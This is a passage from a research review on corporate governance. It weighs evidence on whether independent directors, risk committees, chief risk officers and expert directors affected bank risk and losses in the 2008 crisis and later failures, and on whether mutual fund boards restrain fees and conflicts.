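The average company's shares lost 29%. Companies with a proportion of outside directors ten percentage points higher had returns about 4 percentage points lower, with a margin of error of 3.3 points calculated from the reported statistics. The estimate controls for country, industry, size, debt, ownership and the previous year's share return. Francis and colleagues found no significant effect of formal independence on companies' returns in the same crisis.

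Companies with more outside directors also reported larger writedowns (reductions in the stated value of their assets). They may have owned worse assets, or their directors may have made them report losses sooner, which is part of what shareholders and regulators want directors to do.

Erkens and colleagues found no significant link between outside directors' share of the board and a company's risk before the crisis. Their measures of risk were each company's chance of default within a year, as estimated by the credit-rating group Moody's in December 2006, and the volatility of its weekly share returns from 2004 to 2006. If boards with more outside directors had encouraged excessive risk-taking, their companies should have looked riskier on these measures.

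The test was not very precise, though. The reported figures are compatible with anything from a 13% lower to a 28% higher chance of default for a ten-percentage-point rise in outside directors' share of the board. Both measures also rely on market prices, which did not reflect much of the danger in mortgage securities until 2007.

Companies in which institutional investors, such as pension funds and mutual funds, held more of the shares looked riskier before the crisis and lost more during it. That fits the mortgage example, so shareholders may have pushed for risk, though there is no clear evidence that outside directors did.

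### Why raising capital can hurt shareholders and protect everyone else

Erkens and colleagues found a better explanation in what companies did after the crisis started. Companies with more outside directors raised more equity capital by selling new shares. These sales bring in cash, but they can cost existing shareholders a lot when the company may be unable to pay its debts.

Suppose the bank in the example has made its bet on mortgages and nobody yet knows the result. Ignoring deposit insurance, its shares are worth $9 billion and its debts $88 billion. The board then sells $8 billion of new shares and keeps the money in cash.

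| $ billion | Before the sale | After the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Assets if the gamble pays off | 110 | 118 |
| Assets if the gamble fails | 84 | 92 |
| Value of the debts | 88 | 92 |
| Value of all shares | 9 | 13 |
| Value of the existing shareholders' part | 9 | 5 |

The new investors pay $8 billion and insist on shares worth $8 billion, so the existing shareholders are left with $5 billion. The $4 billion they have lost goes to the lenders, who will now get their $92 billion back even if the gamble fails. The bank's chance of defaulting has fallen from 50% to zero. A board that considered only its existing shareholders would not sell the new shares, though a regulator would want it to.

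Of the 296 companies in the study, 57 raised equity capital during the period, averaging about 2% of their assets. Their shares fell 2.3% relative to the world market in the three days around the announcement. The annual cost of insuring their debts against default also fell, by 0.04% of the amount insured. If investors had mainly taken the announcements as a sign of worse losses to come, that cost should have risen. Both changes are small, but in the directions the example predicts.

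Erkens and colleagues tested whether new capital helped companies survive by pairing each of the 57 companies that raised it with one that had not and whose shares had performed about as well until then. About 2% of the companies that raised capital left the stock exchange during the crisis, compared with 11% of the others. This is weak evidence about failure, because the percentages represent roughly one company and six companies, and a company can leave an exchange because a healthier rival buys it. The companies that raised capital had no better long-term share returns after the announcement than their pairs.

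When Erkens and colleagues left out the 57 companies that had raised capital, the link between outside directors and share returns was no longer significant. They conclude that capital raising explains the link, but the test cannot show that it explains more than part of it, which it probably does. Among the remaining companies, a ten-point rise in the percentage of outside directors was still associated with a return 1.1 points lower, and the original estimate of 4 points lower is well within the 4.6-point margin of error. Leaving out companies that raised capital also removes many that had performed badly.

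Alternatively, companies with more outside directors may have raised more capital simply because they had lost more. The link between outside directors and capital raising weakened when Erkens and colleagues controlled for writedowns, but it remained significant. Outside directors may also have had their own reasons to prefer a safer company to a higher share price, since they tend to lose board seats after a public failure, and those with small shareholdings lose little when the company issues new shares.

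### Other studies measured different things

Researchers often cite several other papers alongside Erkens and colleagues' as evidence about bank boards and the crisis. *Boards of Banks* (Ferreira, Kirchmaier and colleagues, 2025) summarises Beltratti and Stulz (2012), Adams (2012), and Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011), the last of which is about chief executives' shareholdings. An earlier paper, Pathan (2009), covers the years before the crisis, according to *The impact of board characteristics and CEO power on banks' risk-taking* (Fernandes, Farinha and colleagues, 2021). Comparing the outcomes makes the papers' results easier to reconcile.

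| Study | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Erkens and colleagues | Share returns, January 2007 to September 2008 | Worse with more outside directors |
| Beltratti and Stulz | Banks' performance in the crisis | Worse with boards that favoured shareholders |
| Adams | Whether US banks received government money in the crisis | More likely with more independent directors |
| Pathan | Risk-taking by US banks, 1997 to 2004 | Lower with more independent directors |
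| Fahlenbrach and Stulz | Banks' performance in the crisis | If anything, worse when the chief executive owned a lot of shares |

Beltratti and Stulz used an index of how shareholder-friendly a board was, which is broader than independence. According to Erkens and colleagues, Beltratti and Stulz did not establish why banks with such boards had worse results. The two papers cover the same crisis, and their samples of large banks from many countries probably overlap a good deal. Together they are therefore much weaker evidence that these boards cost shareholders money than two independent studies would be.

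Adams's result is hard to interpret. A bank that received money from the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), which the US government launched in October 2008, might have been close to failure. But the government also pressed some of the largest banks to accept capital whether or not they needed it, so that taking the money would not mark a bank as weak. Independent directors may also have been more willing than others to accept capital, as in Erkens and colleagues' study.

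Pathan found lower measured risk at banks with more independent boards, and Fernandes and colleagues suggest that independent directors may care more about complying with regulation. However, the period Pathan studied ended well before the crisis, and lower measured risk in good years is only weak evidence of lower tail risk.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz's finding is about chief executives, but it also bears on whether people who oversee risk should own shares. Owning a large stake in a bank did not make its chief executive careful enough to avoid large losses. The shares may have given chief executives the same reason to gamble that other shareholders had. Or chief executives may have sincerely thought the mortgage bets were good, in which case different incentives would not have helped much. The finding doesn't show that chief executives without shares would have been safer.

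### Whether independence worked differently after the crisis

After the crisis, regulators asked boards to consider depositors and taxpayers as well as shareholders. If independent directors respond to what regulators and other companies expect of them, they should have begun to restrain risk after this change. *Does the Impact of Board Independence on Large Bank Risks Change* (Vallascas, Mollah and Keasey, 2017) tested this with 262 large banks in 45 countries from 2004 to 2014, comparing each bank with itself over time.

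Their accounting measure of risk was the Z-score, which shows how far a bank's profits would have to fall to wipe out its shareholders' money:

Z-score = (return on assets + equity as a share of assets) ÷ standard deviation of return on assets

The standard deviation measures how much the return usually varies. A bank with a 1% return, equity of 8% of assets and a standard deviation of 1.5% has a Z-score of 6, which means its return would have to fall six standard deviations below normal to wipe out its equity. Vallascas and colleagues also measured the volatility of daily share returns and two kinds of tail risk, including the average fall in a bank's shares on the worst 5% of trading days each year.

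Up to 2009, board independence had no significant link with any of these measures. After 2009, banks with more independent boards became safer on all of them, relative to the earlier period, but the change was small. The average fall on a bank's worst days was 5%, and a ten-point rise in independence lowered it by about 0.1 percentage points more than it had before.

Nearly all of that change came from banks that governments had rescued. Vallascas and colleagues identified 54 banks that received public capital between 2007 and 2009. At these banks, the effect of a ten-point rise in independence on the worst days changed by about 0.36 percentage points after 2009, while at the others it hardly changed. The difference between the two groups is less clear for the Z-score, where it could be due to chance. Among banks that were not rescued, those with more independent boards built up slightly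 more capital after 2009.

Vallascas and colleagues think directors of rescued banks became more careful because regulators and the press were watching them. That is plausible, but other causes would produce the same pattern. Governments often attach conditions to rescue money, and these might have reduced risk regardless of who was on the board. The earlier period also includes the crisis itself. If the rescued banks with the most independent boards were in the worst trouble in 2008, their risk would have fallen the most as they recovered, even if the directors did nothing.

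Some evidence suggests that banks with more independent boards were in worse trouble. Vallascas and colleagues found that those whose boards were more independent at the end of 2006 later received more public money relative to their size. This also held among the 40 American banks they tested separately. A ten-point rise in independence raised the odds of a rescue by about 24% in one version of the analysis, but this result was not statistically significant. In a version with more controls, the increase was about 48% and statistically significant.

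This finding and Adams's result count against the idea that independence protected taxpayers before 2008, but they don't show that independent directors caused the rescues. Ferreira and colleagues studied 1,589 listed banks and found that before 2009 banks tended to add independent directors as they grew. Larger banks may also have had more complicated businesses and a stronger case for government help. Vallascas and colleagues controlled for size and several measures of risk, but those controls may have missed some of the complexity.

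### When risk also shapes the board

Risky banks may appoint more independent directors because investors or regulators demand them, so endogeneity is a problem here too. Fernandes and colleagues tried to separate the effect of boards on risk from the effect of risk on boards at 72 listed European banks. They measured risk by the volatility of daily share returns. They estimated three equations together, once for 2006 and once for the crisis, allowing risk to affect the board's independence and size and both of these to affect risk.

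In the raw data for the crisis, banks with more independent boards were more volatile. The equations reversed that result and implied that risk led banks to have more independent directors, who then reduced risk. By these estimates, a ten-point rise in board independence lowered daily volatility by 0.16 percentage points in the crisis, when daily volatility averaged 3.3%, and by 0.04 points in 2006.

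This is what we would expect if banks appointed independent directors in response to risk and those directors then reduced it. But the reversal depends on assumptions that are hard to believe. Separating the board's effect on risk from risk's effect on the board requires a variable that changes the board without affecting the bank's risk in any other way. Fernandes and colleagues used, among other things, the chief executive's age and time in office, and how evenly the bank's income was split between interest and other sources. But a bank that depends on trading income may be riskier than one that depends on interest, whoever sits on its board, and an older chief executive may be more cautious.

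The sample was also small, because only 69 banks had enough data for the crisis estimates. Those estimates included eleven explanatory variables and a separate adjustment for each country. Fernandes and colleagues left out any bank that stopped being listed during the crisis, so their results describe how much the surviving banks' share prices moved and can't show whether independence helped banks survive.

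### When independent directors have more influence

If bank directors serve shareholders, giving independent directors more influence could increase risk. Amin, Mollah and colleagues (2024), in *Independent directors' connectedness and bank risk-taking*, tested this at 424 listed American banks from 2000 to 2020. They treated two organisations as connected if the same independent director sat on both boards, then measured how central each bank was in the resulting network. Banks with better-connected independent directors had lower Z-scores, meaning they were closer to running out of equity, and a larger share of troubled loans.

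The link appeared where the independent directors were powerful and the chief executive was weak, but not where the chief executive was stronger. Amin and colleagues conclude that well-connected directors use their influence to get managers to take risks that benefit shareholders. This is close to what we would expect from the mortgage gamble.

Large and complicated banks may attract well-connected directors, so Amin and colleagues also looked at what happened after such a director died. The bank tended to take less risk. This is better evidence than the correlation, though losing an important director could also reduce risk temporarily by disrupting decisions and delaying new lending. The study compares more and less connected independent directors, so it can't show what would happen if a bank replaced insiders with independents.

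Independent directors' financial expertise may also matter. *How do Board and Ownership Characteristics affect Bank Risk-Taking*, a study of 220 banks in sub-Saharan Africa from 2007 to 2018, found that banks whose independent directors were financial experts took less risk.

### Losses, risk and failure

The clearest result is that shareholders of large financial companies earned lower returns during the crisis when more of the directors came from outside. This is a correlation from a single crisis, and the true effect could be much smaller than the estimate. Share returns are also a poor measure of how well directors oversaw risk, because a board that raises capital in time can lower shareholders' returns while making the bank safer.

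The evidence doesn't show that independent directors generally lead banks to take more risk or less. Mollah, Liljeblom and Mobarek (2021) describe the results as quite contradictory. Some of the confusion comes from treating different outcomes as the same. For example, Amin and colleagues cite Erkens and colleagues as linking independence to more risk-taking, but Erkens and colleagues linked it to larger losses during the crisis and found no significant link with risk beforehand. Studies that do measure risk-taking also disagree. Pathan found less risk with more independent directors in the calm years before the crisis, whereas Vallascas and colleagues found no effect in the years leading up to the crisis or during it.

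There is the least evidence on whether board independence affected failure. Erkens and colleagues' comparison of companies that left the stock exchange suggests that new capital helped some companies survive, but it did not test whether those with independent boards failed less often. Government rescues are a poor measure of failure, because a bank may have been rescued because it was about to fail, because it was too large for the government to risk losing, or because its directors accepted help early. A better test would include the banks that disappeared and identify which rescued banks needed public money.

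## Risk committees, chief risk officers and expert directors

American banks with powerful chief risk officers and active, experienced risk committees had lower tail risk in the financial crisis. But risk did not measurably fall when the law required other banks to add a risk committee or a chief risk officer, so part of the difference probably comes from cautious banks choosing stronger oversight. Banks with more expert directors did worse in the crisis in the United States but better in Germany.

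### How information about risk reaches the directors

Traders and lending officers take a bank's risks, and a separate risk department measures them. The chief risk officer runs that department and combines its measurements into an assessment of the whole bank's risk. A risk committee of directors reviews that assessment, and the full board approves how much risk the bank should take. Before the financial crisis, most banks had only a head of risk, who usually reported to the finance chief and had no say in strategy, according to *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012).

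Suppose a chief risk officer wants to halve the bank's mortgage lending, but the chief executive's bonus depends on growth. If the chief executive sets the risk officer's pay and decides what goes to the board, the directors may never hear about the disagreement. If the risk officer reports to the directors, and only they can dismiss her, she can tell them about it herself. Reporting directly to the board also means that warnings pass through one fewer person, so in the earlier example the board would hear 34% of the engineer's serious warnings instead of 24%.

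The Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law of 2010, requires a mixture of the two arrangements. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, set out its main requirements:

- the risk committee must be separate from other committees, have an independent chair and meet at least once a quarter;
- all its members must understand risk management, and at least one must be an expert in it;
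- the chief risk officer must report to both the chief executive and the committee.

The law originally required a risk committee at listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets, and a chief risk officer at those with at least $50 billion. Congress raised the threshold for committees to $50 billion in 2018.

Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2022) studied how risk committees work in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*. They interviewed 19 committee chairs, 14 of them at banks, for more than two hours each on average, and read the committees' charters. At Huntington Bancshares, the committee appoints the chief risk officer, approves their pay and can remove them. At JPMorgan, the chief risk officer reports to both the chief executive and the committee.

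The chairs spoke mainly to the chief risk officer, often between meetings. Some also questioned people one level below the officer to see whether the answers matched. The chairs rated their confidence that they were getting the right information at 4.4 out of 5, and the frequency of disagreement with management over risk policy at 1.7 out of 5. Their confidence is weak evidence that the system works, because a chair who has never heard about a problem will feel just as well informed. Bank committees spent about half their meeting time on regulatory matters, which left less time for risks that regulators had not asked about.

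### Stronger risk functions and smaller losses

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, a paper that the *Journal of Finance* published in 2013, measured the strength of the risk function at 72 listed American bank holding companies from 1994 to 2009. These companies held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. The risk management index has six parts:

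- whether the bank has a chief risk officer, or someone equivalent, responsible for risk across the whole company;
- whether that person is an executive officer;
- whether that person is among the five highest-paid executives;
- that person's pay, without shares and options, as a fraction of the chief executive's total pay;
- whether at least one independent director on the committee that oversees risk has worked in banking or finance;
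- whether that committee meets more often than the average one.

The index weights its parts using a statistical method that identifies what they have in common. It includes pay as a rough measure of power, on the theory that a risk officer who earns a tenth as much as the chief executive will find it hard to overrule a trading desk. The main index leaves out the risk officer's reporting line, but Ellul and Yerramilli got similar results with a version that included it.

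They used one of the same measures of tail risk as Vallascas and colleagues, the average fall in a bank's shares on its worst trading days, which was 4.7% for the typical bank. Banks whose index was one standard deviation higher before the crisis had about 11% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. These banks also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns. Over the whole period from 1995 to 2010, a rise of one standard deviation in the index was associated with 5% to 13% lower tail risk, depending on the method. A 13% reduction would bring the typical bank's average fall on its worst days from 4.7% to about 4.1%.

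How stronger risk functions would have produced these results is less clear. Banks with a higher index seemed at first to own fewer risky mortgage securities, but that link disappeared once Ellul and Yerramilli accounted for the disproportionately large holdings of the very largest banks. They also separated the risk officer's relative pay from the committee's experience and activity. Lower tail risk in the crisis was linked mainly to the committee measures, and higher profits to the officer's pay. When they compared each bank with itself over the longer period, neither was significantly linked to tail risk on its own.

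### Reporting lines and independent committees

Aebi and colleagues tested whether American banks' share returns from July 2007 to December 2008 differed according to whom the chief risk officer reported to. They had detailed information on 85 mostly large banks, whose shares lost 26% on average. Returns were about 24 percentage points higher where the officer reported to the board, and about 28 points lower where the officer reported to the chief executive, than at banks with neither arrangement.

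These differences are large, but they come from very few banks. Only seven of the 85 had a chief risk officer who reported to the board, and six had one who reported to the chief executive. The margins of error, calculated from the reported statistics, are about 17 and 28 points, so the second estimate only just differs from zero. One or two unusual banks could have changed either result. Aebi and colleagues also could not rule out other differences between the groups.

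Having a risk committee was not by itself associated with better returns. In the sample of 85, banks with a committee had returns 31 points lower, but each committee meeting in 2006 was associated with a return about 5 points higher. By these estimates, a committee would have to meet six or seven times a year before its bank did better than one without a committee, and the average committee met about four times. Frequent meetings might be a sign that directors took risk seriously, but a well-run bank could also have both a committee that meets often and better loans.

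The independence of committee members may matter too. In *Committee Independence and Financial Institution Performance during the 2007–08 Credit Crunch*, Yeh, Chung and Liu (2011) studied the 20 largest financial institutions in each of the G8 countries. Those with more independent directors on their audit and risk committees performed better in the crisis. Independence on the pay and nomination committees showed no such link. The link for audit and risk committees was stronger at institutions that had taken excessive risks, and in countries with civil-law systems, where the law tends to protect shareholders less.

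The result from Yeh and colleagues seems to conflict with the finding by Erkens and colleagues that companies with more outside directors had worse share returns. Both could be right if independent directors help only when they have a specific job and the information they need to do it. But Yeh and colleagues also report a correlation, and institutions that staff their risk committees with independent directors may be more careful in other ways.

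### Whether cautious banks choose strong risk functions

The link between risk functions and risk could overstate or understate the effect of risk officers. A cautious bank may both avoid risky loans and pay its risk officer well, which would make risk officers look more effective than they are. But a bank with a large trading business may hire a powerful risk officer because it needs one, which would make risk officers look useless or even harmful.

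Ellul and Yerramilli found that the banks with the highest tail risk in 1998, the year of the Russian debt crisis, had weaker risk functions than other banks over the next eleven years and did not improve them any faster. Banks that matched their controls to their risks would have strengthened them after such a shock. The finding suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is fairly fixed and shapes both its lending and its controls, so simple comparisons of banks with strong and weak controls probably overstate what the controls achieve.

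The link held when Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, but that comparison can't rule out a change in the bank's attitude to risk, as when a new chief executive both sells risky assets and promotes the risk officer. So they predicted each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened theirs between 1998 and 2000. The link held again, but banks of similar size often have similar businesses, so size could affect risk independently of the risk officer. Ellul and Yerramilli concede that it is very hard to tell whether stronger risk management lowers risk or a change in attitude explains both.

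The Dodd-Frank Act provides a better test because it forced some large banks to add a risk committee or a chief risk officer. Balasubramanyan and colleagues compared these banks with large banks that already had them. They also compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it. Risk fell across the industry after the law passed, but not by more at the banks that had to change than at the others. In the final version of the study, summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023), 3% of 120 estimates showed a significant fall in risk, 14% showed a significant rise and 83% showed neither. The estimates overlap heavily, so the 14% is not good evidence that the requirement did harm.

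Stulz and colleagues found the same for committees that banks set up voluntarily. Of 95 banks with more than $10 billion in assets in 2006, the 34 that had a risk committee were no safer in the crisis than the rest. Risk also did not fall when a bank added a committee between 2003 and 2018.

These results don't necessarily contradict Ellul and Yerramilli's. Every bank in their sample had someone they counted as a chief risk officer by 2008, so by then they were mostly measuring how much power that person had. A bank can obey the law by giving someone the title and ignoring her. A good committee may also allow a bank to take more risk. Suppose directors will accept a possible loss of up to $500 million on a trading position. They will refuse the position if they distrust the bank's estimates and fear it could lose $1 billion, but they will approve it, and may be right to, if a committee convinces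 them that it could lose at most $300 million.

### Why financial experts might raise risk or reduce losses

After the crisis, many people blamed bank directors for not understanding what their banks owned. In *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking*, Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2010) tested this on American banks and other lenders with more than $1 billion in assets from 2003 to 2008. They counted independent directors as experts if they worked at a financial institution, had a finance job elsewhere, taught a subject such as finance or accounting, or invested professionally. Only 22% of independent directors qualified in 2003 and 27% in 2008. About a quarter of the institutions had no independent expert.

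Institutions with more experts had more volatile shares before the crisis and higher share returns in 2006. At large banks, more expertise also went with less capital. These banks then did worse in the crisis. Once Minton and colleagues controlled for property lending and funding, the link with crisis returns remained at large banks but disappeared in the full sample. Aebi and colleagues also found worse returns at banks where more directors had run banks or insurers, though not in every version of their analysis.

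German evidence points the other way. In 2009 Harald Hau and Marcel Thum published a study of the supervisory boards of 29 large German banks. A supervisory board oversees the separate board of managers that runs the bank. Hau and Thum gave each member one point for each of 14 criteria that the member's biography met: three on education, six on financial experience and five on management experience. Banks with higher average scores had smaller losses in the crisis. Public-sector banks had the least qualified boards, and several of them, including Sachsen LB and HSH Nordbank, did disastrously.

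A director's expertise can help a bank avoid mistakes, but it can also help shareholders take advantage of lenders and taxpayers. Suppose a bank with €8 billion of shareholders' money can guarantee some securities for a fee of €50 million a year, with a 5% chance each year of paying out €4 billion. The guarantee would lose €150 million a year on average (50 − 0.05 × 4,000), all of it borne by shareholders. A director who sees only the fee and a good credit rating may approve it, while an expert would not. But the same expert, if loyal to shareholders, would approve the mortgage gamble described earlier, because it shifted losses onto lenders and the state.

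The German public banks may have made more of the first kind of mistake, since their boards understood complex securities poorly. Big American banks had shareholders who rewarded risk and managers who already understood the products, so expert directors may have mostly helped these banks take the risks shareholders wanted. This would explain both findings, but neither study tested it. American banks that planned to take more risk may also have recruited experts to help them, as Minton and colleagues acknowledge. In Germany, public ownership could have led to both unqualified boards and bad investments.

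*Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?* (Hau, Radach and Thum, 2024) repeated the survey for 2023. Closures and mergers had left only 17 of the 29 banks. Competence had risen slightly, but banks that scored well or badly in the first survey tended to do so again, and public banks still lagged. German law has required supervisory boards to have adequate knowledge and experience since 2009, yet the regulator has rejected very few candidates since 2010.

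Hau and colleagues also review later studies from other countries and conclude that competent boards generally go with better performance. But most of those studies measured profits, and the results for risk were mixed. Their table of studies omits Minton and colleagues' paper, which is among the main evidence against their view. They accept that the correlations don't prove causation, but ask why successful banks would have competent boards if those boards didn't help them. One possible answer is that successful banks find it easier to attract good directors.

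### Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups and their investors, roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It put much of the new deposits into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and planned to raise capital. Insurance did not fully cover most of its customers' deposits, and customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

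The bank's risk committee met 18 times in 2022, up from seven the year before, and would easily have counted as active in Ellul and Yerramilli's index. But the chief risk officer, Laura Izurieta, stepped down in April 2022, and the bank did not appoint a successor until late December. The committee therefore had no permanent chief risk officer to question for about eight months, while the Federal Reserve raised its interest rate from below 1% to above 4%.

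The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, led by vice chair Michael Barr and published in April 2023, concluded that the board and management had failed to manage the bank's risks. Directors had not received adequate information from managers or held them to account. Updates to the board did not highlight the bank's difficulty in raising cash until November 2022, although conditions had been getting worse for months. When the bank's own model showed too much exposure to rising interest rates, managers changed an assumption about how long customers would keep their deposits there, which lowered the measured risk without changing the bonds the bank owned. Senior executives' pay depended on short-term profits and share returns, with no measure of risk.

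The review also blamed the Federal Reserve's own supervisors for being slow to see how vulnerable the bank was and to make it fix the problems they found. It said looser rules after 2018 had weakened supervision.

The vacancy probably made things worse, but it can't be the main cause, because the bank bought most of the bonds while it still had a chief risk officer. A strong successor in the spring of 2022 might have persuaded the committee to sell some of them at a smaller loss, or at least challenged the new assumption about deposits. The committee's 18 meetings were of limited use if managers supplied the figures and could change how they were calculated.

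Credit Suisse, a much larger bank, also had a crisis that month, and its rival UBS took it over. Hau and colleagues blame its board's lack of expertise. They cite the journalist Dirk Schütz, who complained that the directors who joined in 2015 included the head of a drug company and a specialist in self-driving cars. This is a single case, picked after the bank had failed, and a board of bankers might have made the same mistakes. In 2021 Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion when one client, the investment firm Archegos, collapsed. Expert directors could have helped only if someone had told them about the danger, and the bank's risk department had also failed. An outside law firm found that traders and risk staff had both seen Archegos repeatedly exceed its limits and had not acted decisively.

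## Mutual fund boards as watchdogs over fees and conflicts

Mutual fund directors have a narrower job than bank directors. They mainly check the fees and conflicts of interest of the firm that manages the fund, and anyone can look up the fees. Early studies found that funds with more independent boards charged less, but later evidence is mixed and the differences are small. Funds whose directors have little or no money invested in them have earned worse returns, though it is doubtful that the directors' holdings caused this.

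### Why the manager and the investors want different fees

A mutual fund pools money from many investors to buy shares or bonds. The investors own the fund, which has no employees. An outside firm, called the adviser, sets up the fund, chooses its first directors and manages its investments for a fee. Most advisers run a family of funds, often with a single board for all of them.

The adviser's fee is a percentage of the fund's assets, so it grows with the fund even if the work barely changes. If a fund doubles from $10 billion to $20 billion, the fee at the same percentage also doubles, while the adviser's costs might rise only from $30 million to $36 million a year.

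| | $10 billion fund, 0.60% fee | $20 billion fund, 0.60% fee | $20 billion fund, 0.45% fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors pay | $60 million | $120 million | $90 million |
| Adviser's costs | $30 million | $36 million | $36 million |
| Adviser's profit | $30 million | $84 million | $54 million |

Cutting the fee to 0.45% would save investors $30 million a year, all of it from the adviser's profit. Someone who invested $100,000 and earned 6% a year before fees would have about $21,000 more after thirty years at the lower fee.

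The Investment Company Act of 1940 makes independent directors responsible for bargaining over the adviser's fees. A majority of them must approve the adviser's contract, normally every year. They must request the information they need to evaluate the contract, and the adviser must supply it. In a mutual fund, an independent director has none of the ties to the adviser that the law forbids, while an inside director is typically one of the adviser's executives.

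Fees are a cleaner test of independent directors than profits or volatility because investors are always better off paying less for a given service. Directors also make the same decision about fees every year and can compare them with what similar funds charge.

Directors have little bargaining power, though, because they almost never dismiss the adviser. Tufano and Sevick (1997), in *Board structure and fee-setting in the US mutual fund industry*, knew of only three cases in which a fund had ended its contract with the firm that set it up. Investors who chose a Fidelity fund presumably wanted Fidelity to manage it.

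### Whether more independent boards negotiate lower fees

Tufano and Sevick studied funds from the 50 largest American fund sponsors in 1992. Fees were lower at funds with smaller boards and a higher proportion of independent directors, and higher where independent directors were unusually well paid. Del Guercio, Dann and Partch (2003), in *Governance and boards of directors in closed-end investment companies*, also found that closed-end funds with relatively low expenses had smaller and more independent boards. Closed-end funds have a fixed number of shares, which investors trade with one another instead of selling back to the fund.

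These results may be weaker than they look. If one board oversees a hundred funds, a study that counts each fund separately treats one board's behaviour as a hundred separate observations. Ferris and Yan (2007), in *Do independent directors and chairmen matter?*, report that the link between independence and fees in both earlier studies lost statistical significance when the researchers averaged the funds in each family.

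Ferris and Yan used a larger sample of 448 fund families, which managed 97% of the industry's assets in 2002. *Directors' Ownership in the U.S. Mutual Fund Industry* (Chen, Goldstein and Jiang, 2006), a draft of a paper that the *Journal of Finance* published in 2008, covered more than 2,400 funds from about the same time. The table uses their estimates to show how the yearly cost of a $10,000 investment changes when independent directors' share of the board rises by ten percentage points. The median fund in Ferris and Yan's sample charged $102 a year on that amount.

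| Estimate | Change in yearly cost | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Ferris and Yan, each fund counted separately | +$1.30 | Yes |
| Ferris and Yan, each family counted once | +$1.50 | No |
| Chen and colleagues, all funds | +$2.80 | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues, funds outside the 25 largest families | −$4.40 | Yes |

The estimates showing higher fees probably don't mean that independent directors raise them. Chen and colleagues point out that regulators and the press were pushing large families to add independent directors, so many of their boards had changed recently. The result for smaller families is what supporters of independence would expect, but it comes from part of one sample.

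None of this tests a change from an inside board to an independent one, because the average fund's board was already 76% independent in 2002. The estimate that counts each family once has a margin of error of about $3.60 on every $10,000, so ten more points of independence could plausibly have saved investors $2 on that amount. That is small for one household, but it would total about $1 billion a year across the $5.4 trillion in the sample.

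Board size had a clearer link with fees. Ferris and Yan found that funds with five more directors cost $9 to $11 more a year. But the link nearly vanished when they left out marketing fees, so large boards may just be more common at funds that pay brokers to sell their shares.

Independence may matter more for drastic decisions such as mergers, which are the closest most funds come to dismissing the adviser. Ferris and Yan cite a study of fund mergers by Khorana, Tufano and Wedge, in which boards were less tolerant of poor performance when every director was independent. The effect did not appear at 75% independence.

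Some evidence from closed-end funds does more to address endogeneity. Souther (2020), in *Does Board Independence Increase Firm Value?*, used difference-in-differences and other methods and found that independent boards made these funds more valuable. Closed-end funds are useful for this question because their shares have a market price, which researchers can compare with the value of the fund's investments.

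Legal independence doesn't rule out business ties, just as it doesn't rule out friendships at other companies. In *Business Networks, Corporate Governance, and Contracting in the Mutual Fund Industry*, Kuhnen (2009) found that fund directors and advisory firms tended to hire each other if they had worked together before. Yet investors in funds with closer ties did not do measurably better or worse. A director who knows an adviser well may be reluctant to challenge it but quicker to notice when something is wrong, and Kuhnen suggests that these two effects cancel out.

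### The trading scandals of 2003

In September 2003, investigators revealed conflicts of interest that investors, who could see the fees they were charged, could not see. Advisers had let favoured traders exploit the way funds set their prices, sometimes in return for investments in the advisers' other funds.

An ordinary American mutual fund calculates its share price once a day, usually at 4 p.m. Suppose a fund has 10 million shares worth $10 each, and news after 4 p.m. makes its investments worth 2% more. A trader who can still buy 1 million shares at $10 will own shares worth about $10.18 each. The trader's profit of about $180,000 comes from the other investors. This practice, called late trading, is illegal. Market timers instead traded rapidly in and out of funds to exploit out-of-date prices, such as those of Japanese shares that had stopped trading hours earlier. By 2005 the industry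 had paid more than $3.1 billion in fines and compensation.

Ferris and Yan used board data from before the scandal to compare the 28 families that regulators had charged and the 420 that they had not. The boards of the charged families were 77% independent on average, compared with 70% across all families. The charged families were also larger, and once Ferris and Yan controlled for size and other traits, the proportion of independent directors was not significantly linked to being charged.

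The study also found no significant link between having an independent chair and being charged. Fund families with an independent chair had 69% lower estimated odds of being charged, but the margin of error runs from 93% lower to 48% higher. Only about three of the charged families had an independent chair, so the study could easily have missed a large benefit.

Having a specific duty to watch prices seemed to matter more. Families with a pricing committee, which oversees how the funds value their shares, had about 83% lower odds of being charged. Families whose directors oversaw many funds, or earned more than the size of the job could explain, had higher odds. These results are suggestive at best, because none was significant at the usual level in a smaller comparison of similarly sized families. Regulators may also have looked hardest at big families, whose directors tend to oversee more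 funds.

### Directors who invest in the funds they oversee

The usual argument for director shareholding is that it gives directors a reason to protect investors. If so, the effect should be visible in mutual funds. Chen and colleagues found that about two-thirds of directors owned shares in at least one of the funds they oversaw. The average director held $267,000 across all of them, but only about $14,000 in any one fund. Directors were more likely to own shares in actively managed funds and less likely to own shares in funds with many institutional investors, who can monitor the adviser themselves. Chen and colleagues interpret this to mean that directors invest where monitoring is most valuable, though directors may simply prefer those funds.

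The total amount that directors owned had no significant relation to fees on its own. It was weakly related to returns the following year. Inside directors' holdings predicted a fund's rank against its rivals better than independent directors' holdings did.

*Does Skin in the Game Matter?* (Cremers, Driessen and colleagues, 2008), a draft of a paper published in 2009, found a much stronger relation. The study compared directors' holdings at the end of 2001 with returns over the next 30 months for 134 actively managed share funds from 19 large families. The quarter of funds with the smallest directors' holdings returned 2.0% to 2.5% a year less than their investment style and market exposure would predict. It made little difference whether the holdings belonged to independent or inside directors. Among the other funds, larger holdings did not reliably go with better returns. Higher fees explained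 only about a tenth to a fifth of the gap in returns between the funds with the largest and smallest holdings.

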